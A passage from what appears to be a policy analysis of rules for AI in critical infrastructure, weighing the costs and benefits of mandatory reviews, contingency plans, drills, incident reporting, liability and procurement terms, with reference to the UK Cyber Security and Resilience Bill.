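The cost of infrastructure failures varies widely. The 2003 blackout in North America cost the US between $4bn and $10bn, well above every threshold in the table except the last. For a cyberattack on London's electricity distribution, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites estimates of £20.6m to £111.4m in lost GDP. The UK's budget watchdog thinks an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add over £30bn to government borrowing, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025), though borrowing is only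 a rough guide to economic loss. A failure at one small town's water company would almost never cost as much as $1.3bn, so a compulsory three-month wait there would be hard to justify.

### A break-even calculation for a real law

The department made a similar calculation for the UK bill. The calculation covers cyberattacks rather than AI failures, but it shows how much the result depends on whose losses are counted.

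The bill would cost data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT about £120m a year. If each attack costs roughly £1.1m, the bill would have to prevent 109 attacks a year to pay for itself, or about one for every eight companies. It would cost another £5m a year across an estimated 11 "large load controllers", companies that remotely adjust how much electricity appliances use. An attack on a large utility costs the company about £436,000 on average. At that figure, each of the 11 would have to avoid about one attack a year to break even, which seems optimistic.

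If the public's losses count, however, preventing one attack like those in the London estimates would cover the £5m annual cost for about four years at the low end and 22 years at the high end.

The department admits it can't estimate how many attacks the bill would prevent. The UK has had similar rules since 2018, but there isn't enough evidence to show how far they reduced incidents. A 2022 review found that 71% of the operators said their boards had become more supportive of cyber security, so the rules may have changed what managers paid attention to. There is even less evidence for AI. Nobody has measured the reduction in risk, which has a large effect on every threshold in the table.

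### Plans don't have to wait

A plan mostly reduces the harm from a failure, so it has a different break-even point:

loss from a failure = cost of the plan / (chance of failure × share of the harm avoided)

If a plan costs $0.5m a year, the AI has a 5% chance of failing each year, and the plan halves the harm, the threshold is $20m. If the chance of failure is 1%, the threshold is $100m, the same as for a review that causes no delay. So the plan looks best where failures are fairly likely and slow enough for staff to respond. An AI that can do its damage before staff can respond still needs a review.

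Requiring a contingency plan is much easier to justify than requiring operators to wait before they deploy AI, because staff can write and rehearse the plan while the vendor is installing the equipment or after the AI is running.

A rule might still delay the launch if the operator fails its drill and has to fix its plan first. But this delay affects only operators whose plans don't work, whereas a fixed three-month wait delays good and bad systems equally.

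### What Gartner's forecast adds

Gartner (2026), a company that sells business research, predicts that by 2028 a misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be something like a flawed update or a misplaced decimal. Gartner recommends a secure override, realistic testing of changes on a digital copy of the system, and a way to roll changes back.

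These are sensible precautions, but the forecast is an analyst's opinion. The announcement gives no probability or method and refers readers to a report for Gartner's clients. It also doesn't define a shutdown, so people could disagree about whether a four-hour regional power cut would count.

Even if the forecast comes true, it is little help to an operator estimating its own risk. A water company, for example, can't use it to estimate the chance that its pump AI will fail. One shutdown in two or three years among the G20's 19 member countries, leaving out its two regional unions, would be roughly a 2–3% chance a year for each country, and each country has many operators.

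### Which kind of rule?

Governments could make plans or reviews compulsory in several ways, and some of them hardly affect launch dates.

| Design | Effect on the launch | Best at finding or preventing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty with inspection | Usually small | Missing inventories, plans and tests | Companies can comply on paper |
| Licence for AI with a lot of authority | Delay before launch and after big changes | Dangerous control decisions | Needs expert regulators |
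| Graded drills | None if staff pass | Fallbacks that don't work | Too late for very fast failures |
| Incident reporting | None | Repeats of failures elsewhere | Staff must notice and report the problem |
| Liability and insurance | The operator or vendor decides | Risks that a company knows about but ignores | Hard to price, and victims may struggle to prove the cause |
| Procurement terms | Usually small | Missing test results and surprise updates | Depends on the buyer's bargaining power |

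A general duty is the easiest to add to existing law and adapts to new technology, but it can be as vague as the one that applied to Knight. Inspectors could make it more concrete by asking for specific evidence. Thapa and colleagues want policymakers to put practical measures ahead of high-level principles. Their priorities include lists of AI dependencies and exercises in which a service runs with reduced functions.

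Licensing is the most expensive design, so it should probably cover only AI that can do a lot of damage before people can intervene. With the invented costs above, a three-month wait could be worthwhile for an AI that controls voltages across a region, where a failure might cost $4bn, but not for one that suggests maintenance dates, where it might cost $10m. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes certifying AI with control and auditability as the top priorities. An AI that staff couldn't override would be refused a certificate, however accurate it was. That seems right for a power grid, though the regulator would have to judge the AI by what it does rather than what the vendor calls it.

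The executive order that the Broadband Breakfast panel discussed explicitly rejects an approval process for AI models like the one for medicines. Castro warned that a future administration could still build one on the same foundations. Licensing particular uses in infrastructure would be narrower, because a developer could release its model before anyone had decided whether it was safe to use for running a dam.

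Graded drills cost less and address the omission that outsiders find hardest to see. A proposed amendment to the UK bill would make data centres hold regular emergency exercises and, after an incident, take steps to reduce the risk before restarting, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment is mainly meant to let the government shut down dangerous AI, and the government hadn't endorsed it, but the exercises would be just as useful for an ordinary failure. The examiner should choose the scenario, since an operator that sets its own test can choose one it knows it will pass.

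Incident reporting is cheap and could eventually supply the missing evidence about how much reviews reduce risk, but its usefulness depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Under the UK's existing rules, operators reported only 13, 12 and 22 incidents in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The government blames these low numbers on a definition that is too narrow. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill would also cover incidents that could have had an adverse effect, and would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment might still leave out near misses that involve no attack, which a reporting rule for AI should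 cover.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the nuclear industry's approach to liability. Developers of the most advanced AI would be liable for catastrophes their models cause, even if nobody proved they were careless. They alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to buy insurance. Without insurance, a developer could cause $50bn of harm and go bankrupt after paying $5bn. Insurers would also have a reason to monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses. Trout presents this as a supplement to regulation.

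Infrastructure operators decide whether to keep a fallback, and they have less reason to pay for one if only the developer is liable for a disaster. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the developer liable encourages safety spending directly but also reduces the profits that fund it, and either effect can be larger. The developer may also pass the cost of liability on to operators, such as hospitals, through higher subscription fees.

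Insurance might not grow much without regulation either. ITIF's *How the Proposed UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Can Unlock Growth* (2025) attributes the UK's underdeveloped cyber insurance market partly to weak regulatory pressure and partly to insurers' inconsistent practices. Insurers also need records of past failures to set fair prices, and hardly any exist for AI in water or energy.

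Procurement terms can take effect before any new law. Many water companies and hospitals are publicly owned, so a government could refuse to fund an AI system unless the contract includes test results, notice of updates and a way to run the service without the AI. The UK government has proposed a more intrusive version for security. Lord Holmes warned that its amendments could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing some technology contracts. For AI that sets pump schedules, it would probably be enough for twenty water companies to insist on the same standard contract.
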